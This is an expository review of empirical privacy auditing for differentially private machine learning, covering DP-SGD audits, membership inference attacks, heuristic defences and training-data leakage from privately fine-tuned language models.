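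These figures are closer to the limit than those from earlier audits with a final-model attacker, but a small gap in epsilon means a large gap in the allowed ratio of TPR to FPR. The best of the four bounds, an epsilon of 7.21, allows a ratio of about 1,350, while an epsilon of 10 allows about 22,000, which is 16 times as high.

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2025) considers an attacker who sees only the starting and final weights but can insert crafted gradients during training. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the paper's experiment on housing data, with 5,000 runs per audit. At a proven epsilon of 24, the original method gave an epsilon estimate of 20.02, and the best valid method gave 18.94. Keeping intermediate models secret therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can craft gradients at every step.

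The table compares the four audits that Dorseuil and colleagues repeated with many training runs. Each bound is an average over 16 repetitions, and the models and datasets differ between rows.

| Audit | What the attacker controlled | What the attacker saw | Proven epsilon | Bound, original method | Bound, best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Poisoned training data | Final model's predictions | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
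| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | Canary's gradient | Inside of the training run | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Canary and starting weights | Final model | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | Canary's gradient at every step | Starting and final weights | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |

Annamalai and De Cristofaro's bound is higher here than in their headline results because this experiment trains only the last layer of the network. Jagielski and colleagues' method was already valid, and their bound rises because the newer method makes better use of the same models.

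Modi and colleagues give a better estimate for an attacker who can plant an image but cannot control gradients or starting weights. They trained 400 models per audit at a proven epsilon of 10. On MNIST, four kinds of canary gave bounds between 2.45 and 3.71. On CIFAR-10, a mislabelled photograph gave only 0.47, and the strongest of three other canaries, built by the method of Jagielski and colleagues, gave 2.93. These figures are generous because they assume a Gaussian curve and use the best threshold without correction.

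### Auditing with a single training run

Training hundreds of models is practical only for small networks. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor includes or excludes each canary by a coin toss, then trains one model. The attacker guesses which canaries were included and may skip any they are unsure about.

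Pure DP caps the accuracy of such guesses, at about 73% for an epsilon of 1, so an unusually high number of correct guesses rules out small epsilons. For example, if an attacker gets 90 of 100 guesses right, epsilon is at least 1.6 with 95% confidence. The canaries all affect the same model, so their scores are not independent, but Steinke and colleagues prove a limit on the number of correct guesses that does not require independence.

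Auditing with one training run gives a much weaker lower bound on epsilon than auditing with many. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the audit on a CIFAR-10 network with 5,000 canaries and an attacker who could see inside the training run. At a proven epsilon of 8, the original method gave a bound of 3.57, and the best valid method gave 3.09. Even if the attacker had guessed all 5,000 canaries correctly, the bound would have been only about 7.4.

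Converting the number of correct guesses to epsilon also weakens the audit, because that number mostly measures typical leakage, while the epsilon of DP-SGD describes rare outputs. A later method by Mahloujifar and colleagues uses the Gaussian trade-off curve for the conversion and reaches 4.39 in the same comparison after correction. One-run audits are weaker still when the attacker sees only the final model. Modi and colleagues used 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images at a proven epsilon of 10 and obtained a bound of 0.20.

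An outside auditor may be unable to train even one model. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, audit a released model using records known to be in its training data and others known not to be. But the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If all the members are books from before 2020 and all the non-members are books from after 2023, an attacker can separate them by vocabulary and topics. A naive audit would then report a leak even if the model had learned nothing from its training data.

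Their method first estimates how likely each record is to be a member from its contents alone, then counts as leakage only the information the model adds to that estimate. It produced bounds above zero for image and text models. But the correction requires a good estimate of those probabilities and some overlap between members and non-members, neither of which is needed when a coin toss decides whether each canary is included in the training data.

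### Lowering the audited epsilon without changing the proof

Modi and colleagues asked whether a trainer could make these audits fail without weakening the formal guarantee. They added a filter to DP-SGD that runs after each pass through the data and removes the five examples in each class with the largest single gradient component. Canaries tend to be unusual and have large gradients, so the filter often removes them before the model memorises them. Over 100 passes, it removes 8.3% of the MNIST training set and 10% of CIFAR-10's.

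The proof requires each score to depend only on the example and the current noisy model, so that the filter doesn't leak information itself even though it looks at private data. Suppose one dataset has examples with scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and an adjacent dataset has the same examples plus a canary with a score of 10. If the filter removes the highest-scoring example from each, the first keeps 7, 5 and 3, while the second keeps 9, 7, 5 and 3. The two datasets still differ in one example, so the next training step has the same guarantee as before. A score based on an example's distance from the dataset's average would not work, because adding the canary would change every example's score.

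The proven epsilon stayed at 10 in the following audits, but the audited one often fell to zero.

| Dataset and canary | Audited epsilon without filter | Audited epsilon with filter |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| MNIST, canary of Jagielski and colleagues | 3.46 | 0 |
| MNIST, mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, canary of Jagielski and colleagues | 2.93 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 |

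In these tests, the filter reduced accuracy on new images by less than one percentage point. It was less successful on the Purchase-100 shopping records. At a proven epsilon of 10, it reduced accuracy from 87.7% to 83.1%, and at a proven epsilon of 6, the audited epsilon rose slightly, perhaps by chance.

The fall from 3.71 to zero also depends on the generous statistics. When Modi and colleagues set aside half of the models to choose the threshold and dropped the Gaussian assumption, the MNIST bound without the filter was 0.18. With 1,000 models instead of 400, it rose to 0.89. The filtered bound was zero in both cases, so the filter still helped, but they could certify little leakage without it.

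An audited epsilon of zero means the attack detected no leakage. The true epsilon of the filtered algorithm could be anywhere between zero and 10. Modi and colleagues say that either the filter makes the algorithm more private than the theory can prove, or stronger audits are needed.

One attempt at such an audit used images optimised to escape the filter. The filter took longer to remove these images, at most about 17 passes instead of about 6, but always removed them before training ended. Attackers who could craft gradients did much better. One attack planted 500 identical gradients just small enough to escape removal, and the filter made no difference to its success.

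Another attack exploited the filter. It planted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group, so nothing cancelled the second. The audited epsilon rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. These figures apply to the whole group of canaries, so they do not contradict a proven epsilon of 10 for one record. The attacker also had to know the filter's settings, and attempts to get the same effect with ordinary inputs failed.

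The filter can remove unusual examples that are not canaries, and average accuracy can hide this loss. Modi and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, where a minority of each class had a different colour from the rest. When the minority made up 0.5% of each class, the filter removed all of it. At 5%, it removed between 21% and 28% of the minority and less than 1% of the majority. A hospital that used such a filter might protect the privacy of patients with rare conditions, but only because its model would learn almost nothing about them.

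### When the code leaks more than it should

If a valid audit gives a bound above the proven epsilon, something is probably wrong with the proof or the code. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues therefore encourage developers to include audits in their routine software tests. However, Dorseuil and colleagues estimate that choosing the best threshold without a statistical correction could flag a correct program in up to one audit in five, rather than the intended one in twenty.

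A weak audit can also miss a serious error. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the audit of Jagielski and colleagues at a proven epsilon of 2, the best method gave a lower bound of only 0.52. If a bug doubled the true epsilon from the stated 1 to 2, an audit with that result would not reveal it, because 0.52 is still below 1.

In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) look inside the program instead. They run it on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. They then run it on an adjacent dataset, with the same random numbers, and force those steps to return the recorded outputs. Everything outside the noisy steps should be identical in the two runs. Any difference means private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it.

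The test also checks whether the program adds enough noise. For example, a program might double a count of patients but add noise as if one patient could change the result by only 1. The recorded inputs to the noisy step would differ by 2, which shows that a stated epsilon of 1 is really 2.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. SmartNoise, a toolkit for private statistics, limited extreme values in a copy of the data but then calculated a result from the original. One extreme record could therefore change the result far more than the noise was meant to hide. In Synthcity, which generates artificial data, one choice of settings reduced the noise to zero. Another generator, from MOSTLY AI, could use its privacy budget twice on the same column but count it once, so the true epsilon was double the reported one.

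The evidence on DP-SGD itself was more reassuring. The tests found no violations in JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, two libraries for private training. Opacus, a popular library for the same purpose, violated the add-or-remove definition by using the exact number of training records, which that definition treats as private, to set the expected batch size. This matters mainly for small datasets.

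A clean result does not prove that a library is correct, because the tests cover only the datasets and parts of the program that the auditor tries. They could easily miss an error that appears only with an unusual dataset, or once in 10,000 runs.

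## Why do realistic attacks fall short of what a large epsilon allows?

Membership attacks on ordinary records do little better than guessing at an epsilon of 8, while audits with crafted gradients find most of the leakage that the same epsilon permits. Two differences probably explain much of this gap. The strongest auditors know or control the rest of the training, which real attackers rarely do. These auditors also choose a record that moves the model as far as clipping allows, and most real records move it much less. Some people are still at risk, because attacks become much stronger when members and non-members come from different sources or when the target is an unusual record.

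### Not knowing the other records

Suppose a clinic measures a hormone in 100 patients and publishes the average. It expresses each value in standard deviations from the population mean, limits it to between −5 and 5, adds up the values and divides by 100. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. One patient can shift the result by at most 0.05, or 1.67 times the noise. The release therefore satisfies Gaussian DP with a $\mu$ of 1.67, which corresponds to an epsilon of 8 at a delta of $10^{-5}$.

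The informed adversary can subtract the other 99 values, so only the noise hides the target. An attacker who knows only the general population cannot subtract them, and the average value for 99 random patients varies by about 0.1 from sample to sample, which hides the target better than the noise does.

| Best accuracy at even odds | Knows the other 99 patients | Knows only the population |
|---|---|---|
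| Patient 5 standard deviations above the mean | 80% | 60% |
| Patient 1 standard deviation above the mean | 57% | 52% |

Only an attacker who knows everyone else and targets the most extreme patient reaches the 80% that the guarantee allows.

Lowy and colleagues define *practical membership privacy* for the less informed attacker. This attacker has a list of $2n$ records and knows that the trainer chose a random half of them, $D$, as the training set. An algorithm $M$ has a practical epsilon of $\tilde\varepsilon$ for that list if, for every record $x$ on it and every set of outputs $S$,

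$$e^{-\tilde\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[M(D)\in S \mid x\in D]}{\Pr[M(D)\in S \mid x\notin D]} \le e^{\tilde\varepsilon}.$$

(The full definition also allows a delta.) The condition resembles pure DP, but its probabilities average over both the choice of the other records and the noise. It also applies to one list, whereas DP must hold for every possible dataset. The attacker's accuracy is at most $1/(1+e^{-\tilde\varepsilon})$, the same formula as for pure DP. Under pure DP, the practical epsilon never exceeds the ordinary one and can be far smaller.

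The best-known result of Lowy and colleagues is for the exponential mechanism, a standard private method for choosing from a fixed set of options. The mechanism picks option $w$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-\varepsilon\,\ell(w,D)/2\Delta)$, where $\ell$ measures how badly the option fits the data $D$ and $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change $\ell$. For certain lists of records, the mechanism's practical epsilon is 1/75 of its ordinary epsilon. An ordinary epsilon of 7.5 then gives a practical epsilon of 0.1, which lowers the limit on the attacker's accuracy from 99.9% to 52.5%.

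Other lists give much less protection. In one simulation, the mechanism chose a central point for a set of numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and its ordinary epsilon was about 28.5. Considering only datasets drawn from the list, instead of every possible dataset, reduced this to 5. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records reduced it further to 2.14. Most of the reduction therefore came from data that were easy to protect. An epsilon of 2.14 still allows an attacker to be right 89% of the time, though Lowy and colleagues call it a meaningful guarantee.

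Uncertainty about the other records mattered more in a simulation with two extreme outliers. The data were close to the worst case, so the list itself gave almost no protection, but this uncertainty reduced an ordinary epsilon of 10 to a practical epsilon of about 0.12.

Both simulations used training sets of only six records, because the exact calculation's running time grows exponentially with the number of records. Lowy and colleagues expect larger datasets to give more protection. They also analysed Gaussian noise added to the average of 100 records. An epsilon of 10, counting only datasets drawn from the list, became a practical epsilon below 0.9, which limits attack accuracy to about 71%. But they set delta to 0.01, or one over the number of records, which is larger than the usual rule of thumb allows. None of the simulations trained a neural network, so they support this explanation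 of the DP-SGD results only by analogy.

Practical membership privacy can also disappear when the trainer publishes more than once. Suppose the clinic publishes an exact average for 99 patients, then another after one more patient joins. Either average alone reveals little to an attacker who knows only the population, but the two together reveal the new patient's exact value. Practical membership privacy lacks the composition rule that ordinary DP uses to account for repeated releases. Lowy and colleagues therefore recommend using practical membership privacy to interpret an ordinary epsilon, not to replace DP.

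### Other people's records as noise

*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) describes the attacker's uncertainty with a trade-off curve. It uses the guessing game from Gaussian DP but treats the other training records as random draws from the population rather than as fixed. The parameter $\mu$ measures the target's effect relative to the combined variation from the noise and the other records. In the clinic example, $\mu$ falls from 1.67 to 0.48 for the most extreme patient, and to 0.10 for the patient one standard deviation above the mean.

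This $\mu$ can be small even for an algorithm that adds no noise. If the clinic published the exact average, the release would not satisfy DP at any finite epsilon, but $\mu$ for the more typical patient would still be about 0.1. Leemann and colleagues show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent also provides some of this protection, and that adding noise to the gradients strengthens it.

Publishing more numbers weakens the protection. If the clinic published exact averages of 10,000 independent measurements on the same 100 patients, a typical patient's $\mu$ would be about $\sqrt{10{,}000/100}$, or 10, and an attacker could identify members with near certainty. A neural network usually has far more weights than training records, so an attacker may learn much more from its weights than from a single average. The formula doesn't apply directly, though, because the weights are not independent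 measurements.

Uncertainty about the other records cannot fully explain the gap. Attackers using LiRA in the earlier experiments did not know the rest of the training set either, yet they detected many members of networks trained without noise. Clipping and noise removed most of that leakage, even at epsilons that guarantee almost no privacy.

Hiding the intermediate models may protect ordinary records, but it does not fully explain the gap either, because the final-model audits described earlier came close to the limit with records designed to be detectable.

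### When the members have something in common

Practical membership privacy assumes that the trainer picks the training set at random from the attacker's list. But a hospital's training set consists mostly of patients who live nearby, so it is not a random half of a national patient list. These patients may differ from others in many ways.

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of their paper on DP and membership inference, models this situation. Suppose a city has several hospitals. A trainer picks one at random and trains a model only on its records, so members come from that hospital and non-members from the others. The attacker does not know which hospital the trainer picked, so before seeing the model they can only guess who is a member.

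The finished model can reveal which hospital supplied the training data. DP limits the effect of one record, but every record carries some of the hospital's characteristics. Swapping one hospital's data for another's changes all $n$ records, and pure DP limits the resulting probability ratio to at most $e^{n\varepsilon}$. With 10,000 records and an epsilon of only 0.01, this limit is $e^{100}$, which is too large to give any protection in practice.

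Humphries and colleagues tested the effect on US census records, using neural networks that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A clustering algorithm divided the people in each income class into two groups with different characteristics. The researchers drew 10,000 members from one group and 10,000 non-members from the other, then ran standard membership attacks that didn't deliberately exploit the grouping. The advantage was close to 1 at epsilons of 1 and above, although the limit for independent data at an epsilon of 1 is 0.46. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the advantage was about 1 at an epsilon of 10. The attacks did far worse when the researchers mixed the two groups and split them into members and non-members at random.

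Clustering divides the data unusually sharply, so the researchers also tried milder splits. In one test, all the members had a high-school diploma as their highest qualification, and the researchers deleted the education column before training. The attacks still did better than on a random split, but by less than with clusters. The networks were about as accurate on new people with the same education as on their training data, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the problem to the trainer.

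Other tests used divisions that arise during data collection. Humphries and colleagues separated heart patients by hospital, students by school and Texas hospital patients by region, and compared two extracts that different researchers had made from the US census. The attacks improved in every case.

These results probably overstate what an attacker learns about any one person. Every non-member comes from outside the hospital, so an attack can score well just by recognising the hospital's records. It might label all of the hospital's patients as members, including those whose records the trainer left out.

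But membership of the group can itself be sensitive. Humphries and colleagues give the example of a government that trains a model on its citizens' passport photographs. An attacker who finds that someone's photograph does not fit the training data might conclude that the person is not a citizen.

### Small classes and unusual records

Some records are much easier to detect than others even when members and non-members come from the same population. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) studied how exposure depends on the number of training examples per class. They fine-tuned image networks without DP, so their results describe how much protection the data alone can give.

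They began with a simple classifier that compares each new image with the average of each class's training examples. The mathematics resembles the clinic example. If a class has $S$ examples, one example shifts the class average by an amount proportional to $1/S$, while the random choice of the others makes the average vary in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$. The ratio of the two is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$. For large $S$, the attacker's advantage on a record $x$ is approximately

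$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR} \approx \frac{c_x}{\sqrt{S}}\;\phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right),$$

where $c_x$ depends on how far the record lies from its class average and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Four times as many examples halve the advantage.

Real networks followed almost the same power law. Tobaben and colleagues trained only the last layer of a large pretrained network on several image collections, then attacked it with LiRA, using 256 shadow models. On logarithmic axes, the attacker's advantage fell with a slope of about −0.5 as the number of images per class grew, except at the lowest false positive rates. By this rule, the advantage on a rare condition with 50 X-rays would be ten times that on a common one with 5,000. Networks that other researchers had trained from scratch were more exposed than the fitted formula predicted.

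The most exposed record benefits much less from extra data. On Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue images labelled for cancer, high quantiles of exposure fell with slopes between −0.48 and −0.57, but the maximum fell with a slope of only −0.27. A hundred times as many examples would therefore reduce the advantage by a factor of about 10 on a typical record and about 3.5 on the most exposed record.

Tobaben and colleagues also estimated how much data would reduce an attack's success to the level DP permits at an epsilon of 1. For two classes and a false positive rate of 10%, this takes about 160 examples per class for the average record and about 7 million for the most exposed record. The second figure comes from a long extrapolation and is very rough, but it suggests that collecting more data is not a practical way to protect outliers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, even the average record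 requires about 19,000 examples per class. Tobaben and colleagues point out that with so much data and a good pretrained network, training with DP often reduces accuracy by almost nothing.

### Testing defences on the most exposed records

Many heuristic defences try to hide members without a formal guarantee, and they often appear to protect privacy as well as DP-SGD does, with better accuracy. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that the usual tests average over too many records, use weak attacks and compare the defences with poor versions of DP-SGD.

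Averaging an attack's success over all records can hide a complete leak about one person. For example, an algorithm that outputs 1 if a particular person is in the data and 0 otherwise reveals that person's membership with certainty. But on a dataset of 50,000 records, an attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so the algorithm would pass a test that pools all the records.

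Ordinary networks have a less extreme version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the average TPR was 4% but one record's TPR was 99.9%. They measured each image's exposure separately, using 20,000 CIFAR-10 networks trained without any defence. Even among the 500 most exposed images, the TPR was only 63%, so very few images were as exposed as the worst one. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

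Training 20,000 networks for every defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries that resembled the most exposed images, trained 64 networks per defence and scored the attack only on the canaries. They tested five heuristic defences on CIFAR-10, with a target of at least 88% accuracy. The attack exposed many of the canaries under all five defences.

- HAMP randomises a network's confidence scores but keeps the order of its predictions. LiRA detected only 2.1% of ordinary members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attack that used only the predicted labels detected almost three times as many.
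- Data-free knowledge distillation trains the final network on artificial images instead of the private ones. It looked like one of the safest defences on ordinary records, but the attack detected 72.2% of mislabelled canaries.
- SELENA trains several networks on different parts of the data. For each image, the final network learns only from networks that did not train on that image. The attack detected 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, but 52.7% when the training data could also contain a duplicate, because other networks could learn the wrong label from one copy and pass it on through the other.
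- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, so mislabelled images are poor canaries. When Aerni and colleagues used unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet and attacked the network's internal features, they detected up to 65%.

The remaining defence, RelaxLoss, keeps the training error from falling too low. It also failed to protect mislabelled images.

Aerni and colleagues then tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and accepted whatever epsilon resulted. At 88% accuracy, DP-SGD's epsilon was above 3,000. HAMP, the best of the heuristic defences, exposed ten times as many canaries and was slightly less accurate. At 91% accuracy, DP-SGD's epsilon was above 100 million, but attacks on heuristic defences with similar accuracy had at least 5.5 times the true positive rate of attacks on DP-SGD.

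This protection must come from how clipping and noise affect these particular canaries, which the worst-case analysis does not describe, since an epsilon of 100 million cannot explain it. However, DP-SGD no longer gave reasonable privacy when Aerni and colleagues pushed it to about 92% accuracy. They suggest that a network may have to memorise rare training images to classify similar ones correctly, in which case no defence could combine the highest accuracy with good protection for outliers.

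The comparison covers only CIFAR-10 and attackers who see only the final model. Aerni and colleagues attacked DP-SGD with standard LiRA because they knew of no better attack in this setting. A better attack could narrow DP-SGD's lead.

### A study that favoured training without DP

Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured its accuracy and privacy after each pass through the data. If they stopped training early enough, networks trained without DP could be both more accurate and harder to attack than those trained with DP-SGD.

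Among the DP-SGD settings tested, adding no noise gave the best balance of accuracy and measured privacy. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for weights whose error stays low when they change slightly, gave an even better balance. Finding such weights usually helps a network perform well on new data. Adding DP noise to this optimiser made the balance worse.

| | Liu and colleagues | Aerni and colleagues |
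|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Network pretrained on ImageNet | No public training data |
| Alternatives to DP-SGD | Early stopping and other methods that reduce overfitting | Five heuristic defences |
| Version of DP-SGD | Original algorithm, batches of 32 | Recent improvements, tuned for high accuracy |
| Attacks | Loss threshold, and a neural network trained with one shadow model | LiRA, or an attack adapted to the defence |
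| Main measure of privacy | Average error of the attack on members and non-members | TPR on canaries at an FPR of 0.1% |

The disagreement is probably due in part to the pretrained network. Fine-tuned networks tend to leak less than networks trained from scratch, so DP had less leakage to remove. The small batches also put DP-SGD at a disadvantage, because each step averaged the noise over only 32 examples. Finally, an attack's average error can be close to that of guessing even when the attack fully exposes a few members.

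When Liu and colleagues looked at outliers separately, the results were again unfavourable to DP. Compared with ordinary training, DP-SGD protected outlying non-members better but left outlying members more exposed. This conflicts with the good results that Aerni and colleagues found for outliers, though the attacks and training methods were too different for a direct comparison. The five defences that Aerni and colleagues tested did not include early stopping or sharpness-aware minimisation, so the two studies leave open whether a pretrained network with early stopping would protect its most exposed records from LiRA.

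### What a failed attack can establish

A failed attack can set an upper limit on how often that attack succeeds against a particular kind of record. In Aerni and colleagues' design, each of the 500 canaries is in the training data of 32 networks, so an attack has 16,000 chances to detect a member. If it detected none, its true detection rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, assuming the chances were independent.

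This limit would not apply to other records, other attacks, or an attacker who later learned most of the other training records. Testing only on mislabelled images would have made SELENA look much safer than it was, and testing only with LiRA would have done the same for HAMP.

Aerni and colleagues note that people also rely on encryption methods such as AES that have no proof of security. But people trust AES because it has withstood years of public attempts to break it, whereas these five defences failed as soon as someone tested them on suitable records. If a cipher is later broken, a hospital can stop using it for new messages, but it cannot recall a network that other people have downloaded. The network therefore has to withstand future attacks as well, and a DP guarantee with a large epsilon rules out very few of them.

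## Do language models trained with differential privacy leak their training text?

Language models trained with DP rarely repeat secrets word for word, even when epsilon is far too large to guarantee anything. It is less clear how well DP hides whether a text was in the training data. One set of experiments found heavy leakage at an epsilon of 8, but some of its figures are higher than DP allows, so they are doubtful. The guarantee also usually covers only one short stretch of text, so it doesn't fully cover a secret that appears in many.

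### What counts as a record

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. If a hospital trains one on its letters, the model might complete "Anna Smith suffers from" with a diagnosis that appeared in a single letter.

A trainer applying differential privacy to text can protect each fixed-length sequence, each document, or everything one person wrote, and the same epsilon means something different in each case. A 3,000-token letter fills about three sequences of 1,024 tokens, so sequence-level DP treats it as three records. The stated epsilon then applies to each sequence, and the guarantee for the whole letter is weaker.

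Even when differential privacy covers everything each person wrote, it protects a fact less if several people mention it than if only one does. For example, Anna's diagnosis may appear in letters from her doctor, a specialist and her sister. Removing any one author's letters would still leave the diagnosis in the data.

Most DP training of language models is fine-tuning. A developer first pretrains the model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and someone else then trains it further on a smaller private dataset. Using DP only for fine-tuning does not protect people whose text was used in pretraining. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) warn that calling such a model "private" can give a false sense of security, because fine-tuning does not erase what the model has already memorised.

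In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion weights, leaks training text after private fine-tuning. The model could often still reproduce more than 460 passages from its pretraining data. At an epsilon of 0.1, the best of four fine-tuning methods lowered this number only to about 430.

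### Planted secrets and the measure of exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known early test of DP on text in *The Secret Sharer*. They planted a sentence of the form "the random number is 281265017" in a small collection of English text, trained a model on it, and measured how much the model helped an attacker guess the number.

The attacker lists all the possible numbers, which form a set $R$, and ranks them by how likely the model considers each one. The exposure of the planted number is

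$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

With a billion possible nine-digit numbers, exposure ranges from 0 for the number ranked last to about 30 for the number ranked first. Each additional point halves the number of guesses the attacker needs. In these experiments, a search algorithm always recovered the number when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

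| Epsilon | Model's error on new text (loss) | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No DP | 1.17 | 31.0 |

The attacker could extract the number after it had appeared only once in the data when the model was trained without DP, but failed when it was trained with DP, even at an epsilon of a billion, where the formal guarantee provides no meaningful protection. An exposure of 2.8 means that about 144 million wrong numbers ranked ahead of the right one. As in the later experiments on images, clipping and a little noise protected the number far better than the guarantee required.

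Real secrets can leak too. The same researchers trained models without DP on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails a US regulator published. They extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they examined.

These results leave open how well DP protects against membership inference, which *The Secret Sharer* treats as a separate problem from extraction. In the paper's test of Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, random phrases planted up to 10,000 times in the training data reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction. But only about one in 1,000 phrases that were never in the data would score as high, so an attacker who already had the phrase could be fairly sure it was in the data.

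The private models' scores are also too imprecise to rule out a small leak. Each model had only one planted number, and about one in seven numbers absent from the training text would reach an exposure of 2.8 by chance.

### Better canaries for text

Developers often test language models by planting strings of random tokens in the training data, and report that the models memorise little. Researchers who extract real training text report more memorisation. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that the results differ because these researchers look for the text that is easiest to extract, while random strings are not the easiest text to memorise.

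The canaries were 1,000 ordinary passages, in most cases with a single token added to the end. One version uses the rarest tokens in the fine-tuning data. Another uses the token to which the model assigns the lowest probability of coming next. Such endings are rare in training, so if the model later assigns one a higher probability, the canary was probably in its data.

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model fine-tuned without DP, the simple loss-threshold attack detected 49.6% of these canaries at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 4.2% of earlier canaries.

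For a model trained with DP at an epsilon of 4, the audit gave a lower bound on epsilon of about 1. This is only a small part of the permitted leakage. But the attacker could only plant text and measure the finished model's loss, with no shadow models and no control over gradients. Panda and colleagues believe no earlier audit of a language model had certified any leakage under these conditions. The bound may also be low because they trained the model only once.

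In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the canaries. For the Enron emails, they prompted Google's Gemma 3 to write a plausible internal email and raised its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 0.8, the emails look normal. At 2, they start normally and then become incoherent, and at 3 they are mostly gibberish.

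The best canary temperature depends on how much the model can learn. Many trainers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. At rank 4, the smallest tested, Gemma 3 1B memorised canaries with temperatures of 0.8 to 1 most easily. At rank 64, the best temperature was 2. Completely random tokens made poor canaries for LoRA, but a model that could change all its weights memorised them well.

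The choice of canary also mattered under DP. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B with so little noise that the Gaussian DP guarantee had a $\mu$ of about 13,000. Their more realistic estimate of $\mu$, 572, would still permit a perfect attack. Each canary appeared once. Only the canaries written by Gemma gave an estimated $\mu$ above 1.35, which corresponds to detecting 75% of members at a false positive rate of 25%. Real emails, random tokens, rare pairs of tokens and invented personal details all stayed below 1.35, so an audit that relied on them would have missed the leak.

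All of these methods require planting text before training. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* proposes a way to audit existing models. Web text already contains many random strings, such as cryptographic keys and hashes, which can serve as canaries. An auditor can generate new strings in the same format to use as non-members.

### Leakage from privately fine-tuned models

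Marek and colleagues made the broadest comparison of fine-tuning methods. They mostly used Pythia models, whose pretraining data is public, so they could choose private datasets that were similar to that data or different from it. The similar datasets were books, computer code and Enron emails, and the different ones were German Wikipedia articles and summaries of chat conversations. The privacy guarantee applied to individual chunks of 256 tokens.

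The paper compared LoRA with three other methods. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, head fine-tuning changes only the last layer, and prefix tuning leaves the weights unchanged and learns extra vectors that the model processes before the text.

The attack was RMIA with a single comparison model. In the stronger version, that model was a shadow model fine-tuned the same way on a different part of the same dataset. In the weaker version, the attacker had only the public model from before fine-tuning. The table gives the attack's AUC on Pythia 1B at an epsilon of 8. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

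| Method | Different text, shadow model | Similar text, shadow model | Different text, public model | Similar text, public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Head fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that private data leaks more when it resembles the pretraining data, even if the two do not overlap. But the difference between the averages is small, and head fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern. They also recommend LoRA as the most consistently protective method. That advice does not hold for the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B, where the stronger attack reached an average AUC of 0.98 against LoRA on similar text and 0.68 against prefix tuning.

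The results for the stronger attack should be read with caution, because some of them are impossible under the stated guarantee. Under pure DP, the highest possible AUC is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is also the limit on accuracy when members and non-members are equally likely. At an epsilon of 0.1, this is 0.525, and a small delta barely changes it. But the benchmark reports an AUC of 0.80 for full fine-tuning on computer code at that epsilon, slightly higher than the 0.78 it reports at an epsilon of 8. The scores near 1 for Pythia 1.4B are also suspicious, since a Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of $10^{-5}$ allows an AUC of only about 0.88.

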